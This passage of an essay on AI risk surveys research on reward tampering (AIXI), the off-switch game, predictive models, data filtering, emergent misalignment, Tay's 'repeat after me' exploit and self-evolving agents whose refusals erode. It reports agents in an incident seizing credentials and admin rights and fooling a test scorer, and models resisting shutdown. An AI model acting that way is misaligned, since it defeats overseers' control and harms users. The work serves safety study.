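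A tendency to keep options open can also be real and still make little difference. If an agent has a million equally likely plans and one is to seize a power station, the tendency might triple that plan's probability, but only to three in a million.

Defenders of the instrumental argument can reply that it applies even to machines whose goals are not random. Developers train agents to finish long and difficult tasks, and access to more tools often helps. The agents in the Hugging Face attack obtained internet access, other people's login details and administrator rights because these resources seemed useful for passing a test. This is evidence about particular agents trained to be persistent, and it does not depend on counting reward functions.

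The same agents did much less to keep themselves running. METR reports that one coordinator told another agent to go ahead with an experiment only if it accepted "permadeath", meaning that its run would probably be ruined for good. The other agent accepted, reasoning that its own task could no longer be saved. When Hugging Face cut off access, one agent waited for the service to recover. This behavior is compatible with Omohundro's argument, in which survival is valuable only as long as it serves the goal. But it does mean we should not expect every capable agent to fight for its own existence.

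### AIXI and interference with reward

The purest version of a machine that learns from everything it perceives exists only on paper. Marcus Hutter, a German computer scientist, introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical model of an ideal general learner. At each step AIXI receives an observation and a reward. It considers every computer program that could be producing what it perceives, drops those that conflict with anything it has seen, and gives each of the rest the weight

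2^(−length of the program in bits)

A program that is three bits longer than another thus gets an eighth of its weight, which favours simple explanations. AIXI then calculates the total future reward it could expect from each action under each program and picks the action with the highest weighted average. No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs and could not always determine what they would do. AIXI serves as a standard for perfect learning from experience.

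AIXI is as general as the early argument assumed, and its only purpose is to maximise reward. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a practical agent approaching this ideal would eventually interfere with the source of its own reward.

"Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward" describes a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to show how good the state of the world is. A camera points at the box and passes the number to the agent as its reward. The agent could conclude that its reward is the number on the box or the number the camera sees. So far these numbers have always been equal, so its past experience can't show which explanation is right. The agent could find out by putting a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

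Some invented figures show why it would. Suppose that honest work earns 0.5 a step, that 1,000 steps remain, and that the camera explanation is three bits longer than the box explanation. If these are the only two explanations left, their probabilities are 1/9 and 8/9. If the camera explanation is right, the paper raises the agent's total from 500 to 1,000. If it is wrong, the agent wastes one step and loses at most 0.5. The expected gain is at least

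1/9 × 500 − 8/9 × 0.5 ≈ 55

The agent should therefore run the test even though it thinks the box explanation is much more likely. The result will support the camera explanation, because the reward comes through the camera. From then on, the agent has a reason to stop anyone from taking the paper away. Cohen and his colleagues argued that it would keep using more resources to make that less likely, which would probably be catastrophic for people who needed the same resources.

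The argument needs several assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about the world.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands what it could gain from an experiment.
- It has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that its reward comes from the camera.
- The experiment costs little.
- An agent with enough possible actions can probably find a way to control its reward, unless some theoretical reason rules this out.
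- A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat people who try to stop it, if winning is possible.

The last two assumptions restate the early argument's claims about means and correction. The case for danger depends heavily on them, because an agent that covers its camera in a locked room harms nobody. The paper derives the conflict from the agent's purpose, but it largely assumes that the agent would win.

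Turner raised a different objection in an online essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). In reinforcement learning, reward changes a network's weights, but the resulting network need not plan to get more reward. The CoinRun agent, for example, never learned to pursue even the coin, so it would have no reason to tamper with the part of the computer that awards points. Goal misgeneralisation and Cohen's argument therefore describe different machines, because a system cannot pursue only its reward and also pursue something that merely used to go with reward.

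The agents in the Hugging Face incident came closer to Cohen's machine. They tried to fool the scorer, alter the records it might read and replace the programs it would test them on. Their written reasoning was explicitly about passing. But they were trying to pass one assigned task, and METR found no sign that they planned to keep securing reward into the distant future. Cohen's conclusion depends on that long-term goal, because an agent that wants one pass can stop once it has it.

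### The off-switch game

If a machine with a fixed purpose has a reason to avoid being switched off, making it uncertain about its purpose might remove that reason. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, analyzes this idea using a model of a robot and its owner. The robot's goal is to do what its owner wants, but it has only a rough estimate of how much the owner would like the result of a particular action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the owner decide whether to switch it off.

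Call the value of the action to the owner U, and let being off be worth 0. The robot compares these expected values:

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | average of U |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Wait for an owner who always chooses correctly | average of U, counting every negative value as 0 |

Waiting for the owner's decision is never worse than the other choices, because the owner allows good actions and stops bad ones. Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. On average, acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2, while waiting is worth 6. The robot leaves its switch alone because it can learn something from the owner's decision.

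This answers Good's worry, which Turing's talk of cutting the power had left open, but only under conditions. Owners make mistakes. Let p be the robot's probability that the action is good, and let e be the owner's chance of making the wrong decision, whether the action is good or bad. With values of 10 and −10 as before,

value of waiting = 10 (p − e)

value of acting at once = 10 (2p − 1)

Waiting is the better of these two when e is less than 1 − p, so the robot should defer to the owner only if the owner is less likely to be wrong than the robot thinks its own action is.

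| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, owner never wrong | Wait, owner wrong 1 time in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 7.5 |

The robot tolerates a fallible owner when it is 60 per cent confident, but acts without him when it is 95 per cent confident. Learning could therefore weaken the protection, since a robot that learns more about its owner's wishes will usually become more confident. If its confidence is justified, ignoring the owner does no harm. But Ryan Carey pointed out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that the robot's designers may have given it a mistaken model of what people value. It could then become certain of something false and treat the owner's attempt to switch it off as an error.

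A fast robot may also leave its owner no time to judge an action. The owner can then only guess, so e is 1/2, and the robot gains from waiting only if it already thinks the action is more likely to be bad than good. Wiener's operator, who has a working switch but does not know when to use it, is in this position.

The game is hard to apply to present systems because developers do not usually build language models to keep an explicit estimate of what their owners want. The human side of the game is easier to recognise. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run, found that agents were using an improvised message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run.

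## Is a machine that only learns to predict dangerous?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had learned to get results by being rewarded for them. But developers usually add rewards late in a language model's training. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of the data and computing go into an earlier stage, pretraining. In this stage the model only learns to predict text. If learning to predict is dangerous by itself, the danger should appear here, before anyone has given the model a task.

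### Predicting the next word

Developers first cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads the tokens so far and gives every token it knows a probability of coming next. Training then compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next. The penalty for one token, called the loss, is

loss = −log₂ p

where p is the probability the model gave to the actual token. This formula measures the loss in bits. Developers usually take a different logarithm, which only changes the unit.

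Suppose the text reads "The kettle whistled because the water was" and the next word is "boiling". If the model gave "boiling" a probability of 1/8, its loss is 3 bits. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, a probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, and a probability of 1/1,024 gives a loss of 10 bits.

Inside the model, each token has a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. Training adjusts the weights to push each score up or down in proportion to

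t − p

where t is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for every other token. If "boiling" had a probability of 1/8 and "cold" had 1/4, the push on "boiling" is 7/8 upwards and the push on "cold" is 1/4 downwards. Rosenblatt's perceptron used almost the same correction, with a yes-or-no answer in place of the probability. The difference is that a language model passes the correction back through all its layers, so it also learns which features of the text to look for.

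Overconfidence raises a model's loss. Suppose that in texts of a certain kind the next word is "rain" three times in four and "snow" otherwise. A model that gives "rain" 75 per cent and "snow" 25 per cent has an average loss of 0.81 bits. If it gives each word 50 per cent, the average is 1 bit. If it gives "rain" 99 per cent and "snow" 1 per cent, the average is 1.67 bits, because the loss is so large whenever the word is "snow". The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people write each word.

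### Knowledge without a stated goal

A model can lower its loss a good deal by learning grammar and common phrases, but to lower it further, it has to learn facts and skills. It has to multiply to continue "Three tickets at £14 each came to £", and it has to learn which moves are legal to continue the record of a chess game. Learning what landlords want and what the law allows helps it continue a landlord's letter to a tenant who has not paid.

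*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares the collection of training text to a camera pointed at the world. The model is trained only on what the camera records. But what people write depends on their surroundings, so a good predictor has to learn about those surroundings as well as the writers. This makes a language model far more general than any learning machine of the 1950s, and nobody had to list the subjects it should learn.

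The loss does not specify how the world should be, however. Samuel's draughts program learned from positions that its own moves had helped bring about, whereas a language model in pretraining learns from text that somebody has already written. If the model predicts the word "cold" in a sentence about a kettle, the prediction does not cool the kettle or make later training text easier to predict.

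The trained model may still have a goal. According to Hubinger and colleagues, a model with a low loss could be using a loose collection of rules of thumb or a model of the world. It could also be an agent that seeks accuracy over the long run, or one that predicts well for now in order to gain power later. We can't determine which from the loss alone, just as we couldn't determine from the reward in CoinRun whether the agent had learned to get the coin or to go right.

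Hubinger and colleagues nevertheless think a model is more likely to learn plain prediction than to learn most other goals as intended, because prediction is such a simple goal. Their argument is mostly theoretical, but they hope researchers will eventually confirm its conclusion by inspecting the model's internal workings.

If they are right, people could use a predictor without giving it a goal of its own. They would describe a situation, for example with the title page of a careful scientist's report, and ask what text would come next. Hubinger and colleagues call this the "safest known way" to get human-level or slightly better work out of language models. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, recalls in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* that his first contribution to the field rested partly on a similar hope, that purely predictive learning might produce a safe general machine.

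### Forecasts that bring themselves about

People act on predictions, so a prediction can change what it predicts. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model that forecasts share prices for investors who trade on its forecasts. If it forecasts a fall, the investors sell, and the price falls.

Accuracy does not prevent this and may even favour it. Suppose a bank's customers read a model's forecasts. If the model forecasts failure, they withdraw their money and the bank fails 99 times in 100. If it forecasts survival, they leave their money in and the bank survives nine times in ten. If the model gives the correct probability in each case, its average loss is about 0.08 bits when it forecasts failure and 0.47 bits when it forecasts survival. A model that took its own influence into account and chose the forecast with the lower loss would forecast failure and ruin the bank, only because a bank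 run is easier to predict. Hubinger and colleagues similarly point out that living people are harder to predict than dead ones.

*Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* (2019), which Byrnes labelled as brainstorming, describes how a predictor might start to give manipulative answers instead of pure predictions. Byrnes imagined a system that has learned to fill in hidden parts of files and is then put, by accident or on purpose, where it interacts with people. He argued that it can start to give such answers if its model of the world includes these interactions.

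A commenter on *Self-supervised learning and manipulative predictions* objected that training creates no pressure to manipulate. A poor prediction now might make later predictions easier, but training corrects the model for the poor prediction and gives it no credit for the easier ones. Byrnes was sympathetic and said he thought he had made exactly the same argument a few weeks earlier.

The objection works against a model that would sacrifice accuracy now for accuracy later, but it works less well in the case of the bank, where the harmful forecast is also the most accurate one at the time. Hubinger and colleagues note that training on past text does not determine what a model will do in such a case. The model's predictions never affected that text, so training taught it neither to exploit its influence nor to ignore it.

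One remedy is to ask the model what would happen if nobody read its forecast. People could promise in advance to ignore the forecast whenever a random number generator produces a certain number, and then ask the model to predict that case. The bank's customers would not see a forecast there, so the prediction would not need to account for its own effect on them. But Hubinger and colleagues are pessimistic, because people may still read forecasts from other predictors. They see somewhat more hope in asking about a world that contains no powerful AI.

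### Imitating the wrong author

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, thinks predicting human text has a more basic problem. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he, Cohen and colleagues argue that people sometimes lie or seek power to achieve their goals, and that a model trained to predict their writing learns to continue it as they would. A prompt can then lead the model to write as a character the developers never chose, and the developers cannot check every possible prompt in advance.

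Bengio and colleagues argue that a language model could become more capable than the people it imitates, because it learns from a vast number of writers. Its owner can also run many copies at once, let them exchange information quickly and give them tools. In a system like that, even an instinct for self-preservation no stronger than a human's could be dangerous.

Hubinger and colleagues worry more about machines as authors. In 1990, the best explanation for an exceptionally strong chess game was that exceptional people had played it. By 2022, the best explanation was that a computer had. The same could happen with research. Suppose people write 99 per cent of papers, and one of their papers in 10,000 is brilliant. AI systems write the other 1 per cent, of which one in 50 is brilliant. The probability that an AI system wrote a brilliant paper is

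(0.01 × 0.02) / (0.01 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.67

The figure for papers in general is 1 per cent. Someone who asks the predictor for a brilliant paper will therefore usually get a prediction of what an AI system would write. If the predictor predicts that future AI systems will deceive people, that paper may include a deception, even if the predictor is no smarter than a person.

Hubinger and colleagues found a small sign of this in an older OpenAI model. They had it write an article on the future of AI and then complete a sentence naming the author, and it wrote "an AI writer". This was a single example, and OpenAI had also trained the model to follow instructions, which may have inclined it to call itself an AI.

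They suggest asking only for work that people could plausibly have done, and describing the situation so that a human author is the likeliest explanation. Developers could also try to remove AI-written text from the training data. But a dangerous AI could get people to write text that served its goals, and if the work is beyond the ability of any group of people, no description can make a human author likely. The approach therefore can't produce the kind of machine Good expected, one that far surpasses everyone.

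### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues propose to change what the machine predicts. When a text model is trained on the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", it learns that people write such things. Their design, called Scientist AI, would take the sentence only as evidence that somebody wrote it and would separately estimate whether it is true, because the writer may have been mistaken or had a reason to mislead.

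The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data. An inference machine then takes a question and a possible answer and calculates how likely the answer is to be true, allowing for all the theories. Suppose two theories remain, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the answer has a probability of 0.9 under the likelier theory and 0.2 under the other. The machine reports

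0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69

It therefore stays less confident than it would be if it simply adopted the likelier theory.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to act, and goals. Their Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it would output only a probability and keep no memory from one question to the next. It would learn from fixed data, so it could not improve its score by changing the world. Each question would also have only one correct probability, so the machine could not choose an answer for its effects. In the bank example, however, two different forecasts can both be correct once customers react to them. Bengio and colleagues would therefore have the machine answer as if its output could not influence anything.

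A hidden goal might still enter through one of the theories. Bengio and colleagues reply that a theory with a hidden goal takes more bits to write down, so it starts with a lower probability, as in AIXI. Ten extra bits would make it 1,024 times less likely. This argument is persuasive if the machine can calculate the probabilities exactly, but a real machine would have to approximate them with a neural network. They expect the approximation to improve with more computing, but they agree that the danger of hidden goals needs more research. Their 2025 paper is a research plan, so it cannot show how well such a machine would work.

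### Turning a predictor into an agent

A predictor without goals can become part of a system that pursues one. Someone can write a short program that queries the predictor for what a skilled agent would do next to reach a certain goal, carries out the answer, adds the result to the next query and repeats. The predictor's weights don't change, because the person supplies the goal and the program supplies the memory and the means to act. Bengio and colleagues accept that a user could do this with Scientist AI, deliberately or by accident.

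The proposal for Scientist AI includes using another copy of it as a guard. Before the system acts, the guard considers the plausible readings of the safety rules and estimates the probability that the action would break at least one of them. If the probability is too high, it blocks the action.

This could stop an obviously harmful step, but small risks add up. Suppose the guard allows any action with less than a 1 per cent chance of serious harm. If the system takes 2,000 actions, each with an independent chance of one in 1,000, the probability of serious harm at some point is

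1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

The guard would therefore need to assess long plans as well as single steps, and to be at least as capable as the system it monitors. Anyone who wants an unrestricted agent can also leave the guard out, which is one reason Bengio and colleagues call for laws and treaties as well as technical safeguards.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

People can also misuse a predictor without turning it into an agent. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon might only need truthful answers to questions. The harm would then come from what the person does with those answers, so ensuring that the machine has no goals of its own would not prevent it.

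Developers might prevent some of it by leaving the knowledge out of pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strongest filter removed any document that contained two or more terms from a list. It took out about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9 per cent in a shorter final stage. A more selective version used a small neural network to choose which of the suspect documents to keep.

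The researchers tested the models on harmless biology questions related to dangerous work. Always choosing the longest of the four answers would have scored 46 per cent, so they first removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. On a harder version, which scored each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance, though their general abilities did not noticeably suffer.

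They then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning, training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. People who download a model's weights can do this themselves, and earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models showed substantial resistance through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of text on the subject. This is a large improvement, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone able to run that much training could easily run more. They think good training material would be harder to get. The set they used, about 24,000 documents, came from a project that cost more than $200,000, including its tests.

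The filter cannot help when somebody supplies the missing knowledge. When the prompt included a scientific summary containing the answer, the filtered models could use it. An additional safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous subjects reduced this problem but failed when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the summaries.

These results qualify the assumption of generality, because a language model may learn about nearly anything in its data, but its makers have some control over what the data contain. Filtering the data seems to work for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but less well for conduct. Other researchers had removed abusive and harmful text from training data, and some of the resulting models were easier to trick than models that had seen it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that removing documents does not remove a tendency such as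 rudeness, because a model can pick it up without any particular document.

### Do stories about dangerous AI make AI dangerous?

Pretraining text includes a great deal about AI, from technical warnings to science fiction. A model might learn from it that AI systems deceive people and resist being switched off, and then behave that way when told that it is an AI. If so, warnings about learning machines could help cause the behavior they describe.

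Tice and colleagues tested this by training models of the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance*. They used other AI systems to write millions of documents in which an AI faces a difficult choice. In some, the AI acts as its developers would want, and in others it is misaligned, meaning it acts against their intentions. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text for some of the models. For another model, the researchers removed most text about AI, including passages about villains such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The comparison model was trained on ordinary web text and was the only one that started from a *Deep Ignorance* model.

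The researchers then gave each model 4,174 situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one situation, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly follow the AI's own. The added documents covered situations like about two-thirds of these. The researchers left the rest out of the documents to test whether the effect would spread to them.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, matching questions | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
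|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the rise from 45 to 51 per cent could mean that the model was close to guessing. The rise also disappeared on the held-back questions. The fall to 9 per cent is much harder to explain by guessing, and it carried over to the held-back questions. These results are better evidence that stories about good AI help than that stories about bad AI do harm, although the improvement from removing text about AI suggests that ordinary web text has some bad influence.

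Filtering did less than adding good examples. Tice and colleagues point out that the documents they added often show an AI considering the harmful action and rejecting it. A model whose training data never shows such a choice has no example to follow. This fits the earlier finding that removing bad text does not reliably produce good behavior.

After pretraining, the researchers trained all the models in the same way to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. When they also prompted the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the model pretrained on ordinary text. The model pretrained on text about misaligned AI now did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that it may have learned to recognise bad conduct, which could have made such conduct easier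 to train away. They also report that adding such text late in pretraining could produce a more lasting increase in misalignment.

The experiment tested fairly weak models on hypothetical choices, and the researchers trained each version only once because of the cost. A model that picks the right answer to a question about deception may still deceive someone during a long task. Frontier companies also use much more reinforcement learning than Tice and colleagues did, which might strengthen or erase what the models learned in pretraining.

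### Traits nobody meant to teach

Some of the most surprising results come from fine-tuning, in which researchers chose examples and trained the models on them after pretraining. These results are therefore weaker evidence about what models pick up from the internet than they are sometimes taken to be.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write computer code with security flaws. As *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises the result, the models also began to give disturbing answers to open questions unrelated to code, on subjects such as power and harm. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. The models could still refuse directly harmful requests, so the training had not simply removed their safeguards. Other researchers later produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions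 about extreme sports.

This is supervised learning, because the examples show the model which code to write. Pretraining may still help explain the result. Bengio and colleagues note that fine-tuning examples, like a prompt, can lead a model to imitate a particular character from the many in its training text. A person who quietly writes unsafe code may well be careless or hostile in other ways, and a good predictor would have learned this pattern. On this explanation, the fine-tuning changes which kind of author the model imitates and teaches it little about evil.

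Some evidence connects emergent misalignment to the model's earlier training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was broad but uneven across questions. The model's internal activity in response to a question before fine-tuning helped predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. But good examples in pretraining may offer little protection. Tice and colleagues tested whether their documents about well-behaved AI would prevent emergent misalignment and found no benefit.

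Anyone who reads the bad examples in these experiments can see what is wrong with them. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can also pick up a trait from examples that show no visible sign of it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how they told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, and then had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They fine-tuned another model, the student, on the numbers alone. The student sometimes showed a preference for cats too, and even answered with phrases like "Purrfect!"

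The student was only learning to predict numbers, and there were no references to cats in the data. A filter that searches for suspicious words, like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, would have removed nothing. A fondness for cats is harmless, but a company that trains a new model on an older model's output would want to know whether worse traits can be passed on the same way.

Researchers disagree about how far the effect extends. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. If that is right, the effect may have little bearing on pretraining, which changes all the weights. But Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the explanation applies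 to those models.

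## What changes when a machine goes on learning after release?

The language models in those experiments stopped learning before anyone put them to use. The early warnings were about machines that kept learning, and Turing expected his educated machine to go on sharpening its wits in conversation. Many systems of late 2026 fall between the two, because their weights are fixed but they save notes and tools as they work.

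### Fixed weights and growing notes

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an overview from January 2026, reports that language models do not learn after release. This still seems true of the major models in October 2026, and the start-ups that most want to change it are still hiring staff and acquiring computers.

An agent built on such a model can change in other ways. A coding agent might save a summary of how it fixed a fault and read it before the next similar job. It might also write a small program and keep it for later. The weights stay the same, but the agent's behaviour may change, because a language model's output depends on all the text it is given, including notes it saved earlier.

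An agent's notes are easier to correct than its weights, because a person can read a note and delete it, while a lesson learned in training is spread over a huge number of weights. But an agent that works all day may save thousands of notes, and the harmful ones may not look harmful.

Companies also retrain models on fresh data, perhaps every week, and replace the old version only if the new one passes its tests. Snowflake's *Continuous Training in Machine Learning* distinguishes this from continual learning. The difference matters for safety because retraining leaves a natural point to run the tests.

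### Tay

Microsoft's Tay was an early public example of a chatbot that was supposed to learn from its users. Microsoft put it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. On Tay's website, Microsoft promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within 24 hours Tay was posting racist and sexist messages, including praise for Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline.

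Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised that Friday in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that the company had built filters, studied a range of users and stress-tested the bot, but had missed a weakness that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" exploited. Lee did not describe the weakness, though The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Microsoft creates human like chatbot* (2016) reports that anyone could get Tay to post a message by writing "repeat after me" before it.

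Some of Tay's worst posts repeated messages on request, which takes no learning, so they are weak evidence about learning machines. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Tay began by parroting people and later generated offensive conversations of its own. That sounds more like learning, although Lee did not explain in the statement what Tay had stored or how it used that material.

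Either way, the harm came from what people typed. Tay posted both that it hated feminists and that it loved feminism, which would be odd for a machine with a hostile purpose. Some 40 million people in China were using Microsoft's earlier chatbot, XiaoIce, which by Lee's account had caused no such scandal. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* describes XiaoIce as similar to Tay and reports that people often told XiaoIce they loved it. The contrast suggests that much of the difference came from the users, but the two bots also worked in different languages and on different services.

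Microsoft had no trouble switching Tay off. But according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, staff accidentally released the bot again on 30 March while testing it, and had to withdraw it a second time after it posted about drugs.

Tay's testers could study how it behaved with recruited users, but not what strangers would later teach it. Lee concluded that developers cannot foresee every misuse and have to learn from mistakes in public. Learning this way is tolerable for a chatbot that can only post messages, but much worse for a machine that controls a factory or a weapon.

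### How long does a test result last?

Suppose a developer has tested that a system refuses to help with burglary, and the system then learns from its users. Each update to its weights has a 0.1 per cent chance of undoing the refusal. If the updates are independent, the chance that at least one of the first 1,000 undoes it is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

After 100 updates the chance of failure is only about 10 per cent, so a system can look sound for some time and still be likely to fail eventually.

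Real updates are probably not independent, since they share a learning rule, often draw on similar data, and start from the weights that the last update left. If nine of ten systems have a learning rule that never undoes the refusal, and the tenth has a rule that undoes it in 1 per cent of updates, the average risk per update is still 0.1 per cent. But after 1,000 updates the tenth system has almost certainly failed and the others have not, so a system picked at random has about a 10 per cent chance of having failed, compared with 63 per cent if each update carried an independent 0.1 per cent risk.

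Dependence between updates can also make a clean record misleading. Each update might weaken the machine's refusal a little without breaking it, as traffic wears down a bridge. Five hundred updates without a failure would then be poor evidence about the next five hundred.

Testing again helps a great deal. Suppose the developer, again assuming independent updates, collects them in batches of 100, tests each batch before releasing it, and throws away any batch that fails. A batch has about a 9.5 per cent chance of containing a failure. If the test catches nine failures in ten, about 0.95 per cent of batches are bad and get through anyway. Over ten batches, the chance that at least one does so is

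1 − (1 − 0.0095)¹⁰ ≈ 0.09

So retesting cuts the risk from 63 per cent to 9. It also removes some of the appeal of continual learning, because the system can't use what it learns today until the batch has passed. The test checks only for burglary, so a developer who hasn't thought to test for another kind of harm will not notice when an update introduces it.

Personal copies make testing a much larger job. If a million people each have a copy that learns from them, a test of 1,000 questions produces a billion answers every time the developer runs it on all the copies. Gabe Goodhart, an engineer at IBM, says in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that people trust present systems because the weights don't change, so that "if it worked yesterday, it should work today". A model that keeps learning could behave differently for different users.

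### Agents that change themselves

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured what happens to agents' tested behaviour when they alter themselves. The agents retrained their own weights, saved memories, built tools, or rearranged the steps in their work, in each case to get better at ordinary tasks.

The memory experiment is the most striking because the model's weights never changed. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on the large language model Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a standard set of software problems for three rounds, summarising useful strategies as it went. They then asked it for harmful programs, with the summaries in its prompt. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4 per cent before it had any summaries to 54.4 per cent with them, and the share of cases in which it produced working harmful programs rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

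It is hard to tell how much of this comes from what the notes say. Several pages of any coding advice might make any request look like another routine coding job. The cause makes little difference to someone relying on the original test, since the agent stopped refusing either way.

In another experiment, an agent made three independent attempts at each request and combined them into an answer. An automatic search had picked this method because it did well on harmless coding problems. The step that chose among the attempts tended to select detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request is often the most dangerous. The researchers tried simple remedies, telling the first agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, and the second to consider safety when it combined its attempts.

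| | Before the change | After the change | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved strategies: refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Saved strategies: harmful successes | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| New working method: refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| New working method: harmful successes | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The remedies recovered only part of the loss. The second agent was too unsafe to release even before its decline, so the decline matters less than it appears from the figures.

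#### Refunds

Shao and colleagues also simulated a customer service agent that remembered its past conversations and customers' ratings. They ran it for 100 rounds and tested it on ten queries after every tenth round. It behaved steadily until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. They found in the logs that it had granted one unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating, and from then on connected refunds with high ratings.

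Ten queries is a small test, and this was a single simulated history, so round 60 has no special meaning. But the mechanism is plausible, and it shows why a fixed probability per update is a poor model of such an agent, since the first 50 rounds didn't contain the experience that caused the trouble.

When models retrained their own weights, their safety declined gradually. Shao and colleagues measured the safety of models that set themselves coding problems and learned by solving them. Measured every ten steps over 200 steps, safety drifted downwards even though the problems had no harmful content. A short course of safety training afterwards raised one model's score only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its score before the self-training.

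In a further test, researchers gave seven leading models memories of past experiences in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60 per cent of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then chose actions that had scored well in the past but hurt the customer or the business. Without the memories they never did so. But the researchers wrote the memories by hand, so the result shows that misleading memories can lead to harmful choices, but not how often agents form such memories.

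The tool experiments are weaker evidence about learning. Eight models built and reused tools unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average, and the best of six models refused only 7.28 per cent of outside programs that contained hidden malicious code. But a model that can't spot malicious code already has that weakness at release. Saving such a program as a tool adds to the danger mainly because the agent may use it again.

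#### How good results fill a memory with bad habits

*TAME* (2026) explains how an agent that saves whatever succeeded can drift towards shortcuts. Some invented numbers show how fast this could happen. Say a careful method earns a good rating 60 per cent of the time and a shortcut 90 per cent of the time, and half the agent's memories describe each. The agent tries each method in proportion to its share of the memories and saves only the successes. In the next set of memories, shortcuts make up

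(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

If each new set replaces the last, shortcuts make up 88 per cent after five rounds. The agent has only kept what worked, which is how Samuel's program and Turing's child machine were meant to improve. This is another case of specification gaming, but it develops after release, when the developer may no longer be monitoring the agent. *TAME* proposes judging memories for trustworthiness as well as success.

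Later experiments found much the same pattern as Shao and colleagues. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes agents that worked in a simulated household and stored experience only from harmless tasks. Tests every 20 steps showed that unsafe behaviour rose sharply at first and then stayed high, and no model returned to its original level. Safety fell further in runs of more than 800 steps, so the decline doesn't look temporary.

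*MemEvoBench* (2026) removed a memory store built to resemble one that had gone wrong, and unsafe answers fell substantially. An owner who notices the damage can therefore undo much of it by deleting the stored notes, though this means losing the useful ones too.

These agents grew less careful without forming any plan against their makers. Their training to refuse was so shallow that ordinary success eroded it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that evidence of capability is not evidence of safety. A developer who checked only whether an agent had improved at its job would have approved most of the changes in these experiments.

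### Forgetting

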